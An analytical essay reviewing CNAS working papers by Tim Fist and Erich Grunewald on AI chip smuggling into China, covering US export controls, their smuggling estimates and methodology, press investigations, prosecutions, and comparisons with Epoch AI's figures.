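# Fist and Grunewald's CNAS Papers on AI Chip Smuggling to China

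## The export controls and the 2023 forecast

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald wrote two working papers on the smuggling of American AI chips into China, both for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published on 24 October 2023, forecasts that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips each year if they made a concerted effort. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published on 11 June 2025, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

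Fist, an engineer who had worked at the AI hardware company Fathom Radiant, was a fellow at CNAS in 2023 and led the first paper. Grunewald, a former programmer and now a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the first-named author of the second. By then Fist had become director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and remained an adjunct at CNAS. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has long funded research on risks from AI, funded both papers. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, so the conclusions are the authors' own. Much of the groundwork for the forecast is in a longer IAPS report of 4 October 2023, *AI chip smuggling into China*, which Grunewald wrote with Michael Aird, then the institute's acting co-director.

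### What the controls banned

AI chips are processors built to do the arithmetic of machine learning quickly and in parallel. Developers need them in bulk, first to train a model and then to run it for users. Nvidia dominates the market, and its A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) matter most here. Both are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, and buyers usually get them in servers of eight. Grunewald and Aird cite an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s.

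On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls, banned the sale of such chips to China without a licence. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS justified the controls by saying that China uses advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military planning. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. The same package restricted chip-making equipment to keep China from making such chips itself.

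The 2022 rule covered chips that met two criteria. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its peak number of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, had to reach 4.8 × 10¹⁵. The A100 and H100 met both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that stayed legal because their connection between chips was slower than the first threshold. By the 2025 paper's estimate, they were only 10 to 30 percent less capable than the originals.

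BIS closed that gap a year later, on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test, according to its summary of the new rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. The density test stops buyers from getting round the limit with many smaller chips. Officials said it would cover the A800 and H800, the trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported. BIS also extended the licence requirements to more countries, citing reports of diversion through third countries. Controlled chips going to any company headquartered in China also needed a licence, wherever the chips were headed.

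These papers define smuggling as physically bringing a controlled chip into China in breach of US rules. When Grunewald and Aird wrote, a Chinese firm such as Alibaba could lawfully buy H100s for a data centre in Indonesia and use them from China, so Grunewald and Aird excluded such cases. The new rule required a licence for these purchases. BIS only invited comments on remote access, which means renting computing time on someone else's chips abroad.

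### How a legal sale becomes a smuggled chip

US export law still applies to a chip after its first sale. It covers re-export, meaning shipment from one foreign country to another, and the US claims that it binds foreign companies as well as American ones. But in 2023 Nvidia needed no licence to sell an H100 to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia, and smugglers exploit this. A Chinese buyer, or a broker acting for one, registers a company in such a country, which can take days. The company orders servers from a distributor as if for its own use, relabels them as some uncontrolled product when they arrive, and ships them to a trading company in China. Nvidia's own sale is legal under US law, but the shipment to China is illegal, and on paper so is the distributor's sale to a company that intends to re-export the goods.

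Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers would find it harder to obtain chips than to transport them, because so few companies make them. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs 123 kilograms, and they calculated that an Airbus A380 could carry about 550 of these servers, or 4,400 chips. They considered the most likely transit points to be Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines, Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

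BIS had few people to enforce the controls. Grunewald and Aird counted about 550 staff, including about 240 in enforcement, and nine export control officers stationed abroad. The officer in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In 2021 BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks across all controlled products, to confirm that buyers were genuine or that goods were where they should be. BIS can fine offenders, seize shipments, help prosecutors, and restrict a company's access to US goods by placing it on the Entity List. A listing does little against a shell company, which exists only on paper, because its owner can register another. Grunewald and Aird still gave BIS a 70 percent chance of suspecting large-scale smuggling within a year of the smuggling exceeding 25,000 chips annually.

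### The forecast and its conditions

Public evidence of chip smuggling was thin in October 2023. Reuters had found vendors selling small numbers of A100s, and a video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed four H100s, which Nvidia had never been allowed to sell in China. In the 2023 paper, Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, plausibly the low thousands. Independent entrepreneurs, rather than state-backed networks, seemed to be behind most of the trade.

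Fist and Grunewald gave three reasons to expect smuggling on a larger scale. First, the Chinese state, industry and military would want the chips more as AI systems grew more powerful. They noted that Iran and North Korea had built nuclear programmes on smuggled dual-use goods. Second, the gap between legal and illegal chips would widen, because the controls set a fixed threshold while performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Third, there would be more controlled chips, and so more chances to divert some of them, in a market that analysts expected to grow by about 30 percent a year.

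The second reason turned out to be stronger than Grunewald and Aird's report had allowed for. They had guessed that almost nobody would bother to smuggle A100s and H100s if Nvidia could supply China with enough A800s and H800s. Thirteen days after their report, BIS moved to ban those substitutes. The 2023 paper came out a week later and still describes $5 billion of recent Chinese orders as orders for non-controlled chips. Grunewald and Aird had thought those orders covered perhaps 500,000 A800s, which the new rule was about to control.

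The forecast estimates what "PRC-linked actors" could achieve if they aimed for large-scale smuggling and BIS funding stayed at roughly its 2023 level. It does not predict that smuggling on that scale would happen. Grunewald and Aird were more explicit about such conditions. They assumed that people with ties to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, or at least the government's tacit endorsement, would try to smuggle on a large scale; that the United States would adopt no new countermeasures; and that the chip shortage of 2023 would have eased by 2025, the year they modelled. They acknowledged that these assumptions pushed the number above their unconditional best guess. They defended the assumption about countermeasures by arguing that a forecast meant to inform a decision about new measures should not take those measures for granted, because the expectation that they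 will be adopted would then become a reason not to adopt them.

Fist and Grunewald based their numbers on two hypothetical smuggling operations. In one, shell companies place small orders with many distributors. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud-computing businesses as fronts, buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, and send most of the chips to China.

| Central assumptions for 2025 | Shell companies | Cloud-computing fronts |
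|---|---|---|
| Sources of chips | 21 distributors, growing 1.7-fold, with a 60 percent chance that each one supplies smugglers | Nvidia and server makers |
| Buyers | 3 shell companies per distributor | 2 fronts in total |
| Chips per buyer per year | 100 | 8,000 |
| Share sent to China | All | 80 percent |
| Losses on the way | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Chips smuggled (95 percent interval) | 1,500 (10 to 190,000) | 14,000 (900 to 210,000) |
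| Chance of more than 25,000 chips | 13 percent | 33 percent |

Most of these inputs are judgements with very wide ranges. The number of shell companies per distributor, for example, runs from 0.3 to 35. The central values in the first column multiply to about 6,300 chips, four times the reported 1,500, so the simulation presumably gave more weight to poor outcomes for smugglers than the listed inputs suggest. Those in the second column multiply to a little under 13,000, close to the reported figure. Cost would not have been much of a deterrent in either case. The central estimates of the extra cost per chip were 25 percent for the shell companies and about 3 percent for the fronts, if smugglers charged only enough to break even.

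Grunewald and Aird then allowed for factors outside the model, including other chip makers, strategies they had not thought of, and "a general sense" that smuggling at scale is harder than it looks from a distance. Their overall estimate was 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000 and a chance of about 20 percent that the total would pass 25,000. The estimate follows from the interval because they assumed a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric midpoint of its range, and √(150 × 200,000) is about 5,500. Raising the lower end from 150 to 1,500 would more than triple the estimate. The only earlier estimate they knew of was far lower, at about 50 diverted A100s a year, though its author allowed for as many as 40,000.

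The 2023 paper used the same two pathways and its own simulations. Under various plausible assumptions, these gave estimates from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips a year. At the top of the range, about 4 percent of the world's AI chips would have ended up in China illegally in 2025. Because the estimates spanned three orders of magnitude and relied on "many subjective assessments" of how often each trick would work, Fist and Grunewald asked readers to take the results mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible". That reading is fair, since the model shows that no single step in the chain looks impossible and that BIS, as staffed, would struggle to stop the smuggling. The model is of very little help in judging whether the true number would be 2,000 or 50,000.

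In their 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist restated the forecast more precisely: given a concerted effort, there was a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. This fits the original "thousands to tens of thousands", but it is more than double the 5,500 that Grunewald and Aird had expected for 2025. Grunewald and Fist also treated the condition as met, because press reports since 2023 had pointed to a concerted effort. Those reports mostly describe brokers, resellers and shell companies working for profit. Whether this counts depends on how one reads "concerted", but it differs from the state-backed or state-endorsed campaign that Grunewald and Aird had in mind. If ordinary commerce was enough to produce smuggling on this scale, the 2023 forecast had set its condition too high.

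### How many smuggled chips are too many

The 2023 paper sets a strict standard for judging the number of smuggled chips. Fist and Grunewald argued that smuggling would ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single AI lab needs. A frontier lab needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a general-purpose model, and China would have to supply several labs to keep pace with the United States. They worried in particular about models that could help design biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks autonomously. They treated the limit as a matter of degree. A lab can train on fewer or older chips if it accepts more time and expense, and enforcement that fails to stop smuggling still raises the price of each chip.

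Grunewald and Aird had set a very different threshold. They counted smuggling as large-scale only above 25,000 chips a year, a number they called somewhat arbitrary and chose because it would sustain at least one Chinese lab for the next five or so years. At that level the controls have partly failed, while at a few hundred chips a year they are working about as well as anyone could hope. Most of the forecast's range falls between these levels, where the harm depends on how many chips accumulate and who holds them, which an annual count doesn't show. Chips last for years, so 5,000 a year can become a frontier-sized cluster if one buyer collects them, but they remain a nuisance if they are spread among universities and small firms.

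By the stricter standard, the controls were already close to the limit in 2023, when Fist and Grunewald guessed that smuggled chips numbered from the hundreds to the low thousands. They also aimed lower than the ideal in their proposed remedy. They sized their random chip inspections to detect the loss of 10,000 chips or more, which would catch the supply of a large training cluster but not a steady trade of a few thousand a year.

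## How the 2025 paper estimated smuggling in 2024

Grunewald and Fist begin by explaining why nobody has a count of smuggled chips. A US exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so it has little reason to find out where its chips end up. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Outside researchers could trace American chips to Russia's army because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the hardware, but nobody is in a position to do the same in China. Grunewald and Fist therefore think the lack of detailed records is weak evidence of how much smuggling there is. They infer its scale from precedent, incentives, press investigations and online listings.

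### Precedent and incentives

Traders in China have moved American chips in violation of US rules before. Nikkei Asia analysed customs data and found that more than $570 million worth of US chips were shipped from China to Russia in 2022, despite sanctions, up from $51 million in 2021. Bloomberg reported that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Grunewald and Fist add that such trade rarely leads to penalties. The Russian cases show that traders can move thousands of AI chips through a single company, but they don't show how many chips go to China.

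The incentive to smuggle comes mainly from a gap in performance. According to Grunewald and Fist, the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI models as the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. They also cite data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware. Of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 for which the training hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that Chinese developers prefer foreign chips, but weaker evidence of smuggling, because many of those chips were legal when Chinese companies bought them. For example, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s that it had bought before the October 2023 ban.

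In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips sold for a median of 1.3 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. A 30 percent markup is small for a banned product, which suggests either that sellers could get the chips without much trouble or that many buyers were content with legal ones. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers selling 100,000 chips a year at that markup would gross about $900 million, over 16 times what BIS spent on enforcement. They had to assume a smuggling volume to make this comparison, so it can't support their estimate of that volume.

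### The press investigations of 2024

Reports from 2023 described sales of tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s, which Chinese buyers could have stockpiled before the ban. The 2024 reports mostly concerned H100s, which could not have come from legal stockpiles, and some described far larger quantities.

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips in July 2024. Its reporters reached 25 of them, and many said they had dozens of chips a month to sell. According to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024), a summary of the investigation, these quantities could serve a start-up or a small research institution but not a tech giant.

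A month later, two other investigations found much bigger orders. For Swanson and Fu's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (2024), New York Times reporters interviewed more than 85 officials, executives and analysts and visited the electronics market in Shenzhen. One business owner there said he had shipped servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging the delivery for $103 million. Another vendor said companies came to him for 200 or 300 chips at a time. In The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024), Qianer Liu described an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 chips, for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia and a shell company. Both deals cost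 about $50,000 per chip, servers included, which makes each account a little more credible.

Grunewald and Fist sum up this reporting as evidence from six news outlets "totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024". The documented orders don't add up to that many. The three largest transactions in their appendix, of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, total 9,200. The only figure near 100,000 comes from the founder of a Chinese start-up, who told the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. That is one person's guess, and it includes any H100s that arrived in 2023. Swanson and Fu called the scale of the trade unclear. The reports do show that large orders existed, which nobody had documented in 2023, and Epoch AI considers the 2023 paper's expectation of larger-scale smuggling borne out.

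### The Singapore case and Nvidia's Singapore revenue

The largest case in the 2025 paper comes from a criminal investigation. Reuters reports in *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025) that three men are accused of deceiving the server makers Dell and Super Micro about where their servers would end up. Grunewald and Fist describe the case as the suspected diversion of $390 million worth of AI servers with Nvidia chips and treat it as evidence of smuggling into China.

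Singapore's government was more cautious. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and had gone on to Malaysia, but that he did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. The transcript also dates the arrests to 26 February 2025, while Grunewald and Fist date them to January.

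The case has grown since. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that prosecutors now allege that executives of a Singapore group of companies falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers. The alleged deception ran from November 2023 to February 2025, which includes all of 2024, the year that Grunewald and Fist modelled. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged five people and six companies by 13 November 2026. The newest charges concern 917 servers that two companies allegedly bought from one of the accused firms. If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips. But the reported charges are for fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering, and none of them alleges that the servers reached China. If the prosecutors are right, the case is better evidence than any press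 interview that someone lied about buyers on a large scale in 2024, but worse evidence of where the servers went.

The paper's weakest argument is a broader inference from Nvidia's exports to Singapore. Grunewald and Fist write that these exports made up 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and that they rose sharply after the ban on the A800 and H800. They doubt that the region needed so many chips, since founders started only 300 AI companies in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024, fewer than in Germany or Japan. They conclude that a reasonable share of the chips was bound for China.

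Their own footnote undercuts this. Nvidia had explained in its annual report that customers used Singapore for billing and that shipments there made up less than 2 percent of its revenue. According to the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), physical deliveries to Singapore were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and the rest of the revenue billed there involved no shipments into the country. Heijmans (2025), reporting for Bloomberg, specified that this figure was for the three months to October 2024. So most of the chips behind the 18 percent never entered Singapore, and the number of local start-ups doesn't show where they went. Billing through Singapore isn't evidence that chips were diverted elsewhere, though it doesn't rule that out. This doesn't affect the estimate of 140,000, because Singapore's revenue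 share is not one of the model's inputs.

### The online listings

Grunewald and Fist also gathered their own evidence by running automated searches for Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese shopping platforms JD.com and Taobao. They checked each result by hand and kept those that offered a controlled chip, which left 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards, or 132 in total. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, and the stated amounts averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing.

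Applying the averages to all the listings gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 68,400 + 30,000 = 98,400,

which is the "around 100,000 H100 GPUs" that the executive summary gives as the implied stock in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". They expect some listings to be fake or to offer counterfeits. They also expect the search to miss the largest sales, because big buyers would negotiate directly with suppliers further up the chain. In the body of the paper they use the listings mainly as evidence that a market for smuggled chips exists.

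The calculation is doubtful for other reasons too. It takes figures from sellers on one forum who chose to state their stock and applies them to every seller on all three sites. Several sellers may also be advertising the same chips, or chips that they don't yet have. Sellers told the Wall Street Journal that they took preorders, and one vendor told Swanson and Fu that he could order chips for delivery in two weeks. Such dealers may count chips that a supplier has promised as stock. Even an accurate count of stock on one day would not show how many chips arrived over a year.

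### How the model works

Because none of this evidence gives a total, Grunewald and Fist built a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of smuggled chips, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The model has the same two pathways as the 2023 forecast, shell companies and cloud-computing fronts, but they estimated the shell-company pathway from sales within China instead of purchases abroad.

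| Inputs for 2024 | Shell companies | Cloud-computing fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses | 38 to 150 vendors selling into China | 1 to 10 fronts |
| Chips per business | 17 to 1,000 a month | 10,000 to 100,000 a year |
| Share that goes to China | All | 40 to 99 percent |
| Chips per year at the geometric midpoints (a reconstruction) | About 118,000 | About 63,000 |

Grunewald and Fist took the number of vendors from the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70, which roughly matched their own searches. They reasoned that the true number could be half or double that, since some vendors may have nothing to sell or may run several storefronts, while others don't advertise. To estimate the number of fronts, they found about ten small and mid-sized cloud providers in each of four Southeast Asian countries and assumed that at most a quarter of them were smuggling. They capped their estimate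 of each front's purchases at 100,000 chips a year because they reasoned that larger orders would attract press coverage.

Grunewald and Fist then assigned a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only shell companies on a large scale, a 20 percent chance that they used both pathways, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong, which they modelled as noise. They gave shell companies the most weight because almost all the press reports described them.

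The published median can be reconstructed from the midpoints of the input ranges. This reconstruction, which is not the paper's own calculation, assumes that the inputs are lognormal and that each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Each input's median is then the geometric midpoint of its range, as in Grunewald and Aird's estimate. For the shell companies, that gives √(38 × 150), or about 75 vendors, each selling √(17 × 1,000), or about 130 chips a month, for a total of about 118,000 chips over twelve months. Adding the fronts in the 20 percent of cases where smugglers use both pathways raises the overall median to about 140,000, the published figure.

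The reconstruction matches the paper's estimate less well at the upper end. Its 90 percent interval for the shell companies alone is about 14,000 to 1 million chips, whereas Grunewald and Fist's overall range extends only to "several hundred thousand". Their simulation presumably uses narrower or differently shaped input distributions, and the match at the median may be partly luck.

### How much depends on sales per vendor

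The number of chips each vendor sells accounts for about nine tenths of the uncertainty in the shell-company calculation, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale. The number of vendors matters much less because its range spans a factor of four, compared with almost 60 for sales per vendor.

It is also the input with the most confusing support. Grunewald and Fist write that the news reports they collected averaged about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month. That is the bottom of their range, and a few sentences later they describe it as "the bottom end of reporting". It is hard to see how the same number can be both the average and the minimum. They justify the higher range with single orders of thousands of chips and typical monthly orders in the hundreds.

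The table shows what different readings of the evidence would imply for 75 vendors.

| Monthly sales per vendor | Basis | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Average in the press reports, according to Grunewald and Fist | 15,000 |
| 50 | "Dozens" a month, as sellers told the Wall Street Journal | 45,000 |
| 130 | Geometric midpoint of the model's range | 118,000 |
| 250 | One order a month of the size described to Swanson and Fu | 225,000 |

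The lowest row is probably too low. The three largest reported transactions would account for more than 60 percent of it, and journalists are unlikely to have found most of the trade. The midpoint is a calculated figure that depends on setting the upper end of the range at 1,000 chips a month. An upper end of 500 would have lowered the result to about 83,000. Multiplying vendors by sales also counts a chip twice if one vendor buys it from another, and the appendix describes no correction for this.

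Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that their approach probably understates the difficulty of smuggling, because they looked for ways it could succeed rather than ways it could fail. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird acknowledged a similar problem and lowered their estimate. The 2025 model accounts for it only through the weights, which lower the result very little because the model assigns a 95 percent chance that the shell-company pathway operated on a large scale.

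The model's range starts at 10,000, so it also can't support the paper's strongest wording. In the main text, Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips" entered China in 2024. Later they say only that the number was more likely than not above 100,000, which the model does support. In the reconstruction, the chance of that is about 60 percent, so a reader who takes 100,000 as a minimum has roughly a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

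### What share of China's computing capacity was smuggled

Grunewald and Fist compared smuggled chips with the other AI chips that China acquired in 2024. They estimate that smuggled chips provided 1 to 40 percent of China's new capacity for training models, with a median of 10 percent, and 1 to 30 percent of its new capacity for inference (running finished models for users), with a median of 6 percent. These ranges correspond to the 90 percent interval for the number of smuggled chips. The paper's web summary wrongly presents them as applying when the true number is close to the median.

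The comparison includes two legal or domestic sources, Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend line. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2023 rules, and Reuters reported that Nvidia shipped a million of them to China in 2024. For the Ascend line, Grunewald and Fist cite reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 2 to 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the core of a chip. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, and Grunewald and Fist assume that 75 percent of the chips survive assembly, which gives 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. They add their own estimate of what SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, produced for Huawei.

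To convert chip counts into computing capacity, they had to assume what share of its theoretical peak performance each chip achieves in practice. For training, they assumed 40 percent for the H100 and the Ascend 910C and 60 percent for the H20. For inference, they assumed 12 percent for the H100 and the 910C but 80 percent for the H20, whose memory is fast relative to its processing power. If an H100 has seven times the peak performance of an H20, a million H20s are equivalent to about 214,000 H100s for training but about 950,000 for inference. The smuggled share is therefore smaller for inference, even though the number of smuggled chips is the same.

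The Ascend figures probably make the smuggled share look too small. They include every chip Huawei could have assembled from TSMC's dies, whether or not it had done so by the end of 2024. If some dies were still in storage, the actual total was lower and the smuggled share was higher. Grunewald and Fist expected that share to grow in 2025 because the United States restricted the H20 in April and was investigating TSMC's work for Huawei.

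## Whether the estimate holds and what it implies

Nvidia, which is better placed than any outside researcher to know where its chips go, denied in 2025 that they were reaching China illegally. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in May, less than a month before Grunewald and Fist published their estimate, that there was no evidence of diversion. According to Quartz, he argued that the servers weigh "nearly two tons" and are easy to track. That weight fits a full rack of Nvidia's newest processors, but an eight-chip H100 server weighs 123 kilograms. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers the same year that smuggling was "a fact".

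### Huang's admission

On 3 December 2026, Huang dropped his denial and told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. The hearing followed his admission of an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing calls the espionage claim baseless.

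Nvidia still defends a narrower position. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. This could be true whatever the scale of smuggling, because smugglers use shell companies and fronts to hide the real buyer.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public and investors. "It was not a lie," he replied, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, and he said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But he also told senators that he became aware in 2025 that it might be doing so. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, after the company kept Nvidia's staff from inspecting some boxed servers. The May denial may therefore have come before Nvidia had doubts about Megaspeed, though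 it came nearly three months after the arrests in Singapore.

The hearings produced no count of diverted chips. Two days before the Senate session, Huang spent nearly 12 hours with House members and mostly answered that he did not know or could not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire calls that count the most important thing the hearings had to establish and says Huang "could not, or would not" provide it.

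No one, including Nvidia, appears to have published a detailed critique of the 2025 paper's method. Nvidia disputed that smuggling was happening, so it did not need to contest the vendor counts or monthly sales. The model's weakest inputs have had little public testing.

### How others used the number

Quartz reported the paper's range in July 2025 without the median, which is a cautious way to use it. But it concluded that the black market had made the debate over export rules "largely academic". The range doesn't support that, because its low end, 10,000 smuggled chips, would have mattered little beside the million H20s that Nvidia sold to China legally in 2024. Quartz also wrote that more than 70 distributors were selling restricted chips "as of this month". That looks like the Wall Street Journal's count from July 2024, which Grunewald and Fist had already used to set their number of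 vendors. Readers could easily mistake it for new confirmation of the estimate.

Some weeks before the paper appeared, The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* attributed to Grunewald a higher estimate, that smuggled chips made up 10 to 50 percent of China's capacity for training models in 2024. The bottom of that range matches the paper's median estimate of 10 percent of new training capacity.

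### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) contains the most thorough comparison and gives the output of Grunewald and Fist's model more exactly than their paper does. The table shows medians with 90 percent intervals. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

| | 2025 paper's model | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
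|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, total through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is about 25 percent higher than the earlier model's in number of chips and about 50 percent higher in computing capacity. The difference in computing capacity is larger because Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67 percent in the earlier model, with older A100s making up the rest.

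Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, produced the newsletter's figures. He started from the CNAS estimate published in June 2025 and projected it through the end of 2025, so his total is not an independent check on the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI dates his figures to April 2025, which must be a mistake because the CNAS estimate had not yet been published. April 2026 is more likely.

Epoch AI's estimate is only partly independent. It combines two calculations, one based on sales inside China and the other on chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains.

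Epoch AI's sales calculation uses Grunewald and Fist's 2024 ranges for the number of vendors and sales per vendor, so the midpoints again give about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI then assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. It also allows for vendors of different sizes, which raises the total further because a few very large sellers raise it more than many small ones lower it. If Grunewald and Fist set sales per vendor too high, Epoch AI's sales calculation contains the same error.

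The second calculation starts from a list of indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, that were allegedly diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI discounts the list for false or exaggerated allegations, using 80 percent as its central estimate of the list's accuracy, and scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, a rate it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for that rate, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. Lowering the rate from 80 to 10 percent multiplies the result by eight.

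Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the computing capacity on the list. Most of that capacity is B200s, a newer generation of Nvidia chip. Their diversion began in April 2025, according to the Super Micro indictment, so the independent half of Epoch AI's work is much better evidence about 2025 than about 2024.

The following rough calculation of what is left for 2024 is not Epoch AI's. The three largest deals in the press reports came to 9,200 chips. Epoch AI also lists two Singapore entries, worth $250 million and $140 million, which together match the $390 million fraud case. It counts them as about 15,600 H100s, which brings the total to 24,800 chips. Applying the 80 percent accuracy and the 25 percent detection rate gives about 79,000 smuggled chips, and detection rates from 80 down to 10 percent give a range of about 25,000 to 200,000. The estimate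 is probably too low because it leaves out any Super Micro and Megaspeed chips that went missing in 2024, but it also counts the Singapore servers, which may never have reached China.

Epoch AI's narrower interval is also less of an improvement than it looks. Its upper bound is about seven times its lower bound, compared with 45 times for the CNAS model. But Epoch AI combined its supply-chain and sales calculations by averaging random draws from each, and it acknowledges that this narrows the interval and raises the median. Through 2025, the supply-chain calculation alone gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the sales calculation gives 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, closer to the sales figure even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the supply-chain calculation. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria gave feedback on Epoch AI's work.

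The comparison makes the low end of the 2025 paper's range look less likely. It supports the estimate of 140,000 less strongly, because much of the agreement on that number comes from the shared assumption about sales per vendor.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The largest prosecution involves Super Micro, one of the server makers in the Singapore case. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged several people connected with the company, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British think tank BISI, dates the alleged diversion to 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but it explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. It also alleges that brokers took most of the servers to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them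 arrived.

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Grunewald uses data centre capacity to argue for the larger figure. The reported recipient, a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run the servers, and all of Thailand has a few hundred. OBON is therefore unlikely to have been using the servers itself, but the comparison doesn't establish which country they went to.

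The facts about Megaspeed are in dispute. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of them, without saying how many were there, and Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one". Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of the 50,000 having reached China, which seems right given that no one has published an inventory.

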